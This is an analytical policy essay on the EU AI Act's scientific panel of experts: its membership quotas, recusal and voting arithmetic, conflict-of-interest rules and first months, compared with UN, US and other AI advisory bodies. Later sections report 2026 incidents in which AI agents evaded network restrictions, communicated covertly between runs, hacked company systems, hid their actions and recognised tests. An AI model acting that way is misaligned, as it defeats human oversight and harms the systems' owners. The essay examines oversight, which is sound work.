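The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. It allows up to 60 members, four times the number of outside experts on the ESRB's scientific committee. If suitable candidates apply, each EU member state, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three nationals on the panel. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 on a full panel.

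Member states had pressed for these quotas. Kai Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a fully prepared expert. Zenner heads the office of a member of the European Parliament but was giving his personal views. He wanted the Commission to use an exception in the rules that lets it leave a country out if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise.

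The Commission apparently had little need for the exception, since its list of members includes at least one national of every member state, plus one each from Iceland and Norway. Eleven members come from other countries, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The rules allow at most 12 such members, so the quota may have kept out some foreign specialists.

The panel's quotas cover members' nationality but not their employer. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members belong to the same research centre at the University of Cambridge, and two more used to, according to the university. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, says ten of its members are on the panel. These connections could lead to some groupthink, although neither group is close to a majority.

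The Commission selects members after a public call and appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. Under the regulation, it can dismiss a member who loses their independence or breaks confidentiality, but it can't dismiss members at will. The Commission's call for candidates adds a vaguer ground for dismissal, that a member can no longer contribute effectively to the panel's deliberations. Because all 60 terms began together in June 2026 rather than being staggered, the Commission could also replace the entire panel in 2028 without dismissing anyone, by not renewing their terms.

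The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Many agencies provide staff for their advisers, but this secretariat has unusual influence because it manages members' conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure before the panel can adopt them. The Commission also chooses who works on each task, after consulting the chair.

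Unlike the ESRB's scientists, panel members can start work on an alert or another panel task at any time without a request. But the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would have to prepare their own alerts unpaid. Because most members have academic jobs, one who suspects that a new model is dangerous may have to spend weeks of evenings on the case before anyone votes on it.

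### From a suspicion to a qualified alert

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). If the Commission then classifies the model as having systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

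An alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. If a majority of members approve it, the panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure online channel. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it, starting only when the alert is complete. Because the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, an official could delay the decision by repeatedly asking questions.

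The AI Office then either launches measures or closes the alert. It can demand documents from the company, have experts evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states. If the Office decides to act, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur (the member who leads the panel's work on a task) and two contributors to advise on the measures.

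The AI Office must respond to the panel's alerts, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing one. It must give reasons when it refuses to request documents for the panel. The panel might spend months on a warning about a model and learn only that the case is closed. The head of the EPA, by contrast, must explain any proposal for an air-quality limit that departs from the clean-air committee's advice.

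The public might not learn of an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation doesn't specify whether an alert counts as an opinion. The *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, criticised a draft of the regulation for having no deadlines for the panel's requests and no requirement to publish the AI Office's decisions. The final version has deadlines but no publication requirement. The AI Office must report to the AI Board on the panel's requests for company information, so governments will find out how often it refuses them, though the public might not.

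### How recusals could protect a company

The panel can issue an alert only if a majority of all its members vote for it. With 60 members, that is 31 votes. Suppose 12 members recuse themselves because they have ties to the company. If they still count toward the total, 31 of the remaining 48 members, or 65%, must support the alert. If they don't count, 25 votes are enough.

The regulation doesn't settle which reading is right, but its wording favours the first, since a member who leaves the room is still a member. It leaves the details of voting to the panel's rules of procedure, which the secretariat must publish. The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the members' declarations but mentions no rules of procedure.

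Whether recused members count when the majority is calculated could decide many close cases. Suppose that each voting member has a 60% chance of supporting an alert, independently of the others. If all 60 members vote, the alert passes more than 90% of the time. If 12 recuse themselves, it passes about 30% of the time when they still count as members and about 90% of the time when only the 48 voters count. These figures are a rough guide, because real members would discuss the case and influence one another.

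On the stricter count, a recusal has the same effect as a vote against the alert, so a member who recuses herself for fear of favoring a company would help that company. If a developer had funded many members' research, the panel would find it harder to issue an alert about that developer, even if it had never tried to influence anyone. The panel could avoid this by counting only members who are free to vote and setting a minimum number of votes, such as 20, so that a handful of people can't issue an alert.

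Twelve recusals are plausible because only a few companies build the most advanced models, as with reactors. After the D&A Pharma judgment, a member with a tie to one of these companies may also have to stay out of decisions about its rivals.

Members who don't respond would also count against an alert. However, the regulation allows the rules of procedure to provide for votes by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. Not responding would then help the alert. A warning that passed because most members did not respond would not carry much authority, so the panel should exclude alerts from this procedure.

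### Three people see the documents

A good alert will often depend on information that only the company has, such as pre-release test results. The panel can't demand this information itself, so the rapporteur for a task has to ask the AI Office to do so, with the support of at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60). The request must show that the rapporteur needs the information for the task and isn't asking for more than the task requires.

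The AI Office has two weeks to assess a complete request. It weighs the panel's need for the information against the company's trade secrets, and if it approves the request, the Commission formally asks the company for the information. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the company sends, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare what the information is for and describe how they will keep it safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

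These limits are partly sensible, because a leak of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But they create a problem when the panel votes. If the case for an alert rests on confidential documents, at most three of the 31 members who must support it will have read them. The rest have to trust their colleagues' account, which may have to be vague. ICCL argued that the regulation should give the panel access to whatever it needs, because EU law already binds panel members to professional secrecy. It asked the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets, but the Commission kept them.

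Members who act on their own initiative may also lack access to company information. Only an appointed rapporteur can request it, and the Commission does not have to appoint one. Members who suspect a risk that the AI Office would rather not examine may therefore have to rely on published tests and news reports.

### What counts as a tie to an AI company

The regulation requires members to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider during their term, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The final clause may explain why all such contracts are forbidden, or it may limit the ban to contracts that could affect a member's judgement. On the second reading, someone at the AI Office has to decide which contracts are harmless.

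The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) leaves the clause out. It requires that candidates have no job or contract with a provider when they apply or at any time during their term. This is clearer, but too broad if taken literally, because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. The Act's definition of a provider also includes public bodies that put an AI system into use under their own name, even free of charge. A university that built a chatbot for its students might count, which would make all its professors employees of a provider. The AI Office will probably have to narrow the rule, as the EU's judges did for university hospitals that make medicines.

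According to ICCL's submission, an earlier draft stated that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider and made the absence of conflicts a condition of selection. Neither phrase is in the final version. Most ties are therefore handled through the declaration of interests, and the table shows how the rules treat them.

| Tie to an AI provider | Does it bar an expert? | What must the expert declare? |
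|---|---|---|
| Current job or consultancy | Yes | The job or consultancy |
| Past job or consultancy | Not automatically | Anything in the past five years |
| Shares | Not automatically | Holdings above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes |
| Research grant to the expert's institution | Not automatically | Any support in the past five years |
| Employer's contract to test a provider's models | Unclear | Possibly, as support for the institution |

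If Dr Keller advised an AI developer instead of a bank, she would have to end the contract before applying to the panel. But she could apply the next day, because the rules set no cooling-off period, whereas EFSA would make her wait two years. The developer could also keep funding the doctoral post in her department, as long as she declared it and the Commission didn't object.

The rule on shares is also much more lenient than EFSA's outright ban. The €10,000 threshold applies to each company separately, so a member with €9,000 in each of four AI developers would have €36,000 invested in the industry without having to declare any of it in that part of the form. A member might own far more in a former employer's shares. The member would have to declare those shares, but the rules would not automatically exclude that person.

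The hardest cases are probably people whose employers test AI models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel's members have experience in technical auditing and industry, among other fields. An outside organisation that tests a model before its release needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer may also pay for the work. The contract is then with the organisation, not its staff, so the ban doesn't clearly apply to an employee who joins the panel. But the staff of an organisation that gets much of its income from one developer know that their employer has a reason to keep that developer happy.

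The declaration form may not reveal such a contract. It covers "support" received by the member's research organisation, including grants, sponsorship and non-monetary support. Free access to an unreleased model probably qualifies, but an organisation might see a fee for testing as payment for a service. The form ends with a general question about anything else that could seem to undermine the member's independence. A specific question about employers' contracts would be better, since the panel most needs the practical knowledge of people whose employers do this testing.

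In other respects the form improves on the ESRB's. Experts declare when each past tie began and ended, whether they have defended an opinion on the subject in an official position, and what interests their spouses, parents and children have. But like the ESRB's, the form has no questions about fees or the size of grants.

The Commission publishes the members' declarations together with their biographies. Each declaration stays online only while the member serves, and the Commission asks search engines not to show it. This protects members' privacy but will make later research difficult. Lurie and Pham-Kanter could compare the votes of FDA advisers with their interests because the records of old meetings were still available. A similar study of this panel would require saving the declarations while they are online and obtaining the votes, which the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish.

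As with the Commission's expert groups, officials assess each declared tie and can reject a candidate or restrict what a member does. But the call doesn't let them keep a conflicted expert on the panel as the representative of an interest.

### Exclude every conflict, or accept some?

Before the panel was selected, ICCL argued that the Commission should exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan wrote that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They thought the Commission could not "actively manage" conflicts in such a field, although the Act requires it to, and quoted a former head of US workplace safety who believed conflicts "must be eliminated". They also warned that AI companies would successfully challenge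 decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing the D&A Pharma case.

Their later submission also called the draft regulation inconsistent. Under the draft, panel members would have no conflicts, but officials would still have to consider "possible conflicts of interests" when they assigned tasks. ICCL argued that if no member had a conflict, there would be nothing to consider. This is not quite right, because a member may acquire a conflict after joining, or have a tie that matters for one company's model but not for the panel's other work.

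Zenner took nearly the opposite view. He wanted specialists with direct experience of testing the most advanced models, including younger researchers, and complained that earlier expert groups had consisted of generalists who did not work closely with the technology. He wrote that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to attack models in search of weaknesses. He thought this need not be a problem if enough members had no such ties and the panel as a whole was impartial.

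ICCL's weakest point is its optimism about recruitment. It wrote that the Commission would have little difficulty assembling an excellent and impartial panel, because the EU and its member states fund the best academics. But a public grant doesn't stop a professor from also taking a company's money, and the same letter quoted an American antitrust official who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert" in several fields. If companies have captured academia like this, neutral experts will be hard to find. Zenner reported that hundreds of people had applied, which supports ICCL's case a little, but the number doesn't show how many had both the necessary skills and no ties.

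Zenner's argument is weaker in court than in practice. The Lewis group showed that people with opposing interests can produce very good joint advice, but the EU's highest court has held that a joint opinion doesn't remove doubts about one expert's impartiality. If the Commission restricted a company's model with the panel's help, the company could challenge the decision because a single member had worked with a rival. The Commission would struggle to defend it by arguing that the interests of the other 59 members were balanced.

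The final rules are closer to Zenner's position for most ties and to ICCL's for current jobs and contracts. A compromise might be to make the rules stricter for some roles than for others. As one of 60 members, someone who once advised a developer has little influence on a discussion of test methods. But a rapporteur reads a company's confidential documents and shapes what the other members learn about them. If she has recently worked for a competitor, the company has good reason to fear bias and leaks. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns such roles, but the regulation doesn't specify which ties disqualify a member from them.

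### An adviser to both sides

The Brussels Times reported that the AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Abate was also a member of the scientific panel, and the Commission still listed him as one in November.

The two roles are hard to combine because the panel is supposed to give the AI Office an outside view, while the office's lead adviser presumably helps form its own view. Abate could vote on an alert and then advise the AI Office on whether to close it. Article 68 also forbids members to take instructions from anyone when they do the panel's work, which is harder to comply with for a member who has a senior role at the office that receives the advice.

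Neither the Commission's list nor the news report explains how Abate separates the roles. The regulation's conflict rule is about independence from AI companies, so it doesn't bar someone who works for the regulator. The provision closest to this case applies when the Commission asks a member to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission must then check whether this could affect the member's impartiality in a panel task, and reassign the task if so. The provision doesn't mention a permanent post as lead adviser, which creates the same problem on every subject.

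The ESRB's rules are the mirror image of these, since they are stricter about ties to regulators than about ties to industry.

One vote in 60 will rarely decide anything, and Abate may be useful to the panel because he knows what the AI Office is working on. But he could share that knowledge just as well if he attended as a guest without a vote. If he stays on the panel but never votes on alerts, his seat may count as a permanent vote against them. The simplest solution would be for him to give up the seat, and the Commission could replace him from its reserve list of qualified candidates.

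### The panel's first six months

The European Commission took almost a year to appoint the panel. It opened the search on 16 June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and appointed the members on 1 June 2026. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began on 2 August.

By then there were obvious incidents for the panel to examine. OpenAI had revealed in July that one of its AI agents had carried out a hacking attack, and days later Anthropic said that some of its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before they went public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A Commission official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

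The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed loss of control over models, whether people can still monitor what new models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped its restrictions, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

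This is the panel's clearest contribution so far, but its effect is hard to measure because the Commission hasn't identified which questions came from the panel. Any competent official would have asked how many incidents there had been. The question about monitoring looks more like specialists' work, and the panel had just discussed monitoring, but the AI Office has its own technical staff. The Commission was already considering formal steps in July, so the panel more likely improved the requests than caused them. The Treasury's advisers probably had a similar influence on its plan to collect data on repos.

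The panel's members first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions and asked them to suggest topics for future work. They also discussed what to do first on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Almost six months into their two-year term, they were still deciding on the scope of their first projects.

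The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions no qualified alert. This is only weak evidence that the panel has issued none, because the rules don't clearly require the secretariat to publish alerts. But it is plausible that the panel has issued none, since an alert is most useful when the panel knows something the AI Office doesn't, and here the companies had informed the Commission themselves. An alert could still have forced the AI Office to decide within about two weeks whether to act, whereas the formal requests came more than two months after the companies' disclosures.

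Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for faster action in an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk summarised the letter for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them. The panel could help by designing tests that don't rely on developers' claims.

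### A separate forum for industry

Industry takes part through a separate body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum. Its 174 members come from companies, universities and civil society, according to GRIP's *EU appoints members to AI Act scientific and advisory groups*. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent roles, as do standardisation bodies. The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on a broad range of questions about the Act, including technical standards.

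The Forum is open about its members' interests. On 16 November it elected Catarina Santos Nunes as co-chair for commercial views and Laura Lázaro Cabrera as co-chair for non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Santos Nunes is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese provider of an AI-based analytics platform. Lázaro Cabrera works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe on protecting human rights in EU technology law. Santos Nunes has her role in the Forum because of her job, but the same job would almost certainly keep her off the scientific panel, which bans employees of AI providers.

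This division is more honest than the American practice of calling experts "representatives" to avoid conflict checks. A company's employee can explain what a proposed rule would cost without pretending to be neutral, and readers can weigh the advice accordingly. The division is less clear for academics, because a professor whose laboratory depends on company grants could sit among the non-commercial members, and her title would not reveal the funding.

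The panel and the Forum also cover some of the same subjects. At the Forum's November meeting, the AI Office reported on its enforcement work and recent AI incidents, and suggested AI agents as a topic for the Forum's advice. Agents caused the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. The Forum may therefore give AI companies influence over the Commission's thinking on loss of control, although it can't issue qualified alerts.

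ICCL had suggested the Forum as the place for experts whose conflicts keep them off the panel. They could still give their views there, but not to the panel while it discusses a particular model. Under the regulation, however, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders if at least three panel members ask for one, and the Commission must publish the participants and the outcome. An engineer from an AI company could take part in much the same way as EFSA's hearing experts.

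## Whether such panels suit AI safety regulators

An AI regulator could copy the rules of a good nuclear or medicines panel and still get much weaker advice. More of the qualified experts have ties to the companies, AI systems change faster than committees usually work, the companies hold most of the evidence, and there have been few accidents to test anyone's estimates against. Not all of these problems are reasons to avoid a panel, because the regulator's own staff face them too.

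### Finding experts without company ties

AI companies employ many of the people who understand their models best and fund many of the others. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla had earlier studied computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

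Ties can also take forms that older conflict rules handle badly. A university group may depend on computing credits, which are free or discounted time on a company's machines. A former employee may still own shares. EFSA lets experts serve as soon as they have sold their shares, but shares in a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange can be hard to sell.

The United Nations ran into this problem when it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who advise governments. According to the biographies on its *Panel Members* page, at least 11 of them work for, lead or helped found a technology company. Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four have their main job at a big American technology company. The UN had plenty of applicants, more than 2,600 according to the Inquirer, or about 65 for each seat. It may have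 wanted the companies' expertise, or found it hard to balance regions and disciplines without choosing people with company ties.

Nobody seems to have counted the specialists in testing advanced models who have no such ties. Suppose there are 300 specialists in the world and half work for developers, which leaves 150. If a third of those have company grants, credits or shares, 100 remain, and if a fifth of these left a developer in the past two years, 80 remain. If only one in four of them has the time and wants the job, the regulator can choose from 20 people, which is enough for a panel of 15 but not for one of 60.

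A panel that only advises can cope with this shortage of independent experts better than one that decides. The regulator can accept a member with a minor conflict, such as an old grant, and reject advice that looks slanted. But it needs staff who can recognise a slant, and it recruits them from the same small pool at public-sector pay. If the staff can't follow the argument, the advice is in effect binding. One partial remedy is to have two members with different backgrounds write separate assessments before the panel meets. This costs more but lets the staff compare the two.

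### Models that change between meetings

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited research finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The reactor committee's review of the second Fermi reactor took three and a half months. At the pace the panel cited, the tasks AI systems can complete would become 1.4 to 1.8 times as long during such a review, and three to eight times as long over a year. Task length doesn't measure danger, but a regulator's year-old analysis probably describes a different product from the current one.

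This is a strong argument against a panel that examines every model at leisure. By the time part-time professors have read the analysis and agreed on a text, the developer may be about to release the next model. A panel with a veto would be a worse problem, because every release would have to wait for it. A regulator with an advisory panel can act before the panel advises if it has to. But it can also claim urgency whenever it expects unwelcome advice, much as the FDA can avoid a hostile vote by not calling a meeting.

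The regulator's methods change more slowly than the models. Staff may use the same test or rely on the same assumption for several generations of models, such as the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it will after release. The UN panel's members warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. A panel that examined this assumption thoroughly would help the regulator with every later model, even if the review took three months.

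Panels can also work faster than they usually do. The UN's AI panel first met in March 2026 and published its report in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, or almost one per working day. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, needs six to seven years for each round of reports, according to Oweke. Few people with other jobs could keep up the AI panel's pace for long, and working so fast had drawbacks. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complained that the panel had not explained how it chose its priorities or dealt with disagreement.

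### Evidence in the companies' hands

Companies conduct many of the safety assessments of their own AI systems, according to UN India's *AI explained*, a summary of the UN panel's findings. The panel called this a weakness. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel then relied heavily on evidence, such as benchmark scores, from developers and people close to them, without explaining how it corrected for the source of that evidence.

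The panel could hardly have avoided such evidence, because advisers without legal powers see what companies choose to publish, and companies have good reasons to publish their better results. Suppose an unsafe model passes a test by luck one time in 20. If the developer runs 20 versions of the test and submits only the best result, it has a 64% chance of having a pass to submit. The regulator would see one convincing result and might not learn about the other 19.

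An expert who has run such tests would know to ask for the other 19, which is a strong reason to have outside reviewers. Obtaining them requires a legal right to information, but not power over the final decision. The Fed's inspector general could interview staff and examine validation reports but couldn't change the stress tests. Parliament could give an AI panel similar access, or require the regulator to demand documents on the panel's behalf.

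More readers also increase the risk of leaks. If each reader has a 1% chance per year of losing or leaking something important, the annual risk is 3% with three readers and 45% with 60. This is a good argument for a small panel with thorough security checks, but a weaker one for the EU's solution, a large panel on which only three members see the documents.

### Too few accidents to check the estimates

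The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 gave regulators a rare real case to study. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined these events in a September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen.

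They were right not to offer a number. Suppose companies have released 50 advanced models without a catastrophe. Even if all 50 carried the same risk, that record would not rule out a risk of almost 6% per model at the usual 95% confidence level. The record is even weaker evidence about the next model, which will probably be more capable than those 50.

A panel has no better record of past accidents to go on than the regulator has, so its members may rely on their convictions instead. Tucker and colleagues noted that the UN report's emphasis on the most advanced models and catastrophic risk mirrored the research agendas of some of its prominent members, though they didn't question those members' integrity. This is an intellectual conflict of interest, which a list of shareholdings would not reveal. Members who have all spent years warning of catastrophe, or all spent years dismissing such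 warnings, may well agree with one another, but their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

Like the Lewis group, an AI panel could still show that an official range of error is too narrow without offering a better estimate of its own. It could also publish the spread of its members' estimates instead of a consensus. Members and staff could forecast events that happen more often than catastrophes, for example by estimating how many AI agents will escape from test environments in the coming year. The regulator would know within 12 months whose forecasts were roughly right, although skill at predicting small incidents may not carry over to large ones.

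### Borrowed legitimacy and binding powers

A regulator can benefit from a panel's reputation without following its advice. If a minister announces that 15 distinguished scientists "reviewed" a decision, few people will ask whether the scientists agreed with it. The press notice that overstated the role of the Fed's council probably had this effect, perhaps unintentionally. The temptation to use a panel this way is greater for AI regulators because the public is worried about AI and can't test the models itself. On this view, a panel whose advice is ignored is worse than none, since it reassures people without making them safer.

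The objection that regulators can ignore such a panel is convincing when its advice stays secret, but much weaker when the panel publishes its recommendations and the regulator has to respond. Ignoring the panel then becomes embarrassing, as it did for the FDA when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its panel's advice.

Binding powers would stop the regulator from ignoring its experts, but they would also make each conflict of interest more dangerous. Suppose company ties would change the panel's answer in seven of 100 close cases. All seven decisions would change if the panel's answers were binding, but only three or four would change if the panel advised and the regulator's staff recognised and rejected half of the slanted answers. Companies would also have more reason to offer grants and jobs to members of a binding panel. To prevent this, the law would need conflict rules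 so strict that the regulator might not find enough members.

It would also be unclear whom to blame if a panel cleared a model that later caused serious harm. Parliament can question the head of a regulator and often force a resignation, but the regulator would blame the panel, whose part-time members would blame one another or the information they had received. Even a right to delay a release by two weeks would expose members to much of the same pressure, because two weeks can matter a great deal to a company in a close race. For AI, it is better that the panel only advises and the regulator has a strict duty to reply, provided that the regulator has enough competent staff to reply seriously.

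### The UN panel

The UN panel advises governments and doesn't review any regulator's analysis. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). On a panel that advises governments, a member's ties to a government can matter as much as ties to a company. Ukraine abstained from the vote. It had raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's only Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls.

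The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members to keep doing so. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Company employees can serve, but UN employees can't. The United Nations (2025) circulated an earlier draft that only encouraged disclosure but expressly covered potential and perceived conflicts. The final text doesn't mention perceived conflicts.

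The resolution contains no rule on recusal and doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for publishing no declarations and called for a standing conflicts committee with recusal rules. They also wanted to know how much each donor had given. The panel's report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors but gives no amounts. Omidyar has also funded Tech Policy Press, the outlet that published the criticism, as its editors disclosed.

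Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September, four days after the panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident. Ahmed had investigated the panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The brief's published findings are fairly harsh, and the links don't show that it was lenient towards OpenAI. But the panel would have been in a much better position if readers had learned of the links from its own declarations.

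A committee that reviews confidential declarations may not be enough either. The IPCC's committee reported in March 2026 that there were no conflicts among the next climate assessment's authors. The Guardian later identified 20 cases that raised strong concerns, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. One author worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco, but the IPCC listed him under Imperial College London, where he had an honorary post. A public declaration of each member's main source of income would have revealed his job at Aramco.

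In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributed the OpenAI incident to more than poor cybersecurity. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release, says that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The experts warned that stopping these agents did not ensure that people could control more capable ones. They drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, which tests AI models.

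The brief's effect is unclear. On the day it appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, dpa-AFX reported, but they had almost certainly negotiated the text beforehand. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The brief may have strengthened his case. But it reviewed options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any, so governments had no specific advice to accept or reject.

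The panel's future is also uncertain. Its members' terms run until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. But the General Assembly may decide at its session beginning in September 2027 whether the panel should continue.

### A board of chief executives

The US Department of Homeland Security took a very different approach in April 2024, when it created its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as well as academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. They advised the department on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

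That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. Two months later President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the board, and the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, so the board lasted less than nine months.

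Company chiefs, unlike professors, can promise that their companies will do what the framework asks. But they were helping to write standards for themselves, and a strict recusal rule would have excluded much of the board from the discussion. The design made some sense for negotiating voluntary commitments, but it would make very little sense for reviewing a regulator's estimate of how dangerous the members' own products are.

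### Canada's proposal, and what Britain and US states have

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a "technology stability board" like the Financial Stability Board. That body coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*). In September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate AI models before their release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he said it was urgently needed but didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether it would be set up (Global News, 2026).

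If the board closely follows the financial body it is modelled on, officials rather than independent experts will run it. It would resemble the ESRB more than the ESRB's scientific advisers. Officials would bring their governments' interests, and a country with a large AI developer might not want a harsh evaluation of that company's model. A board that tests models would also make its own assumptions about risk, so it would need outside reviewers as much as a national regulator does.

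The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. It tests models and advises ministers but has no power to block a release, and it is not a panel that reviews a regulator's analysis. It also hosts the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks. The report's expert advisory panel advises on the report and does not check the institute's tests. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's panel. He is an obvious choice for each, but governments should not treat agreement among the three bodies as three independent opinions.

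US state laws on advanced AI, including California's and New York's, don't appear to create an outside panel to review officials' own risk analysis. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, assigns oversight to an office within the state's financial regulator.

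### A design for an imagined regulator

Suppose a country creates a regulator that can delay the release of an advanced AI model or attach conditions to it. Four companies develop such models and must notify the regulator 60 days before releasing one. The regulator's staff write a risk analysis and propose measures, and a panel reviews both. The table shows one way to set up the panel.

| Choice | Rule | Main cost |
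|---|---|---|
| Size | 15 members, paid €1,000 a day for 60 days a year | €900,000 a year, and fewer specialities than a panel of 60 |
| Exclusions | No current job, contract, shares or research funding from a developer, and a one-year wait after a job or contract | Few members know the companies' latest practices |
| Recusal | No part in reviewing a model if the member worked for its developer in the past five years or a close rival in the past two | Former insiders miss the cases they know best |
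| Access | Every member who votes on a model may read the evidence in a secure room | More risk of leaks, and slow security checks |
| Deadlines | 21 days to review a model, 90 days to review a method | The panel will miss some errors |
| Duty to reply | A public answer with reasons to each recommendation within 14 days | Staff time, and arguments for companies' lawyers |

The panel's size depends mainly on how often members must recuse themselves. If each member has a 20% chance of having to withdraw from a case, at least nine of the 15 will remain about 98% of the time, so nine would be a workable minimum for a vote. If the chance is 40%, the panel will have fewer than nine in almost two cases out of five. The regulator should therefore check candidates' past employers before appointing them and avoid choosing too many from one company. Only members who are free to vote should count towards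 the majority.

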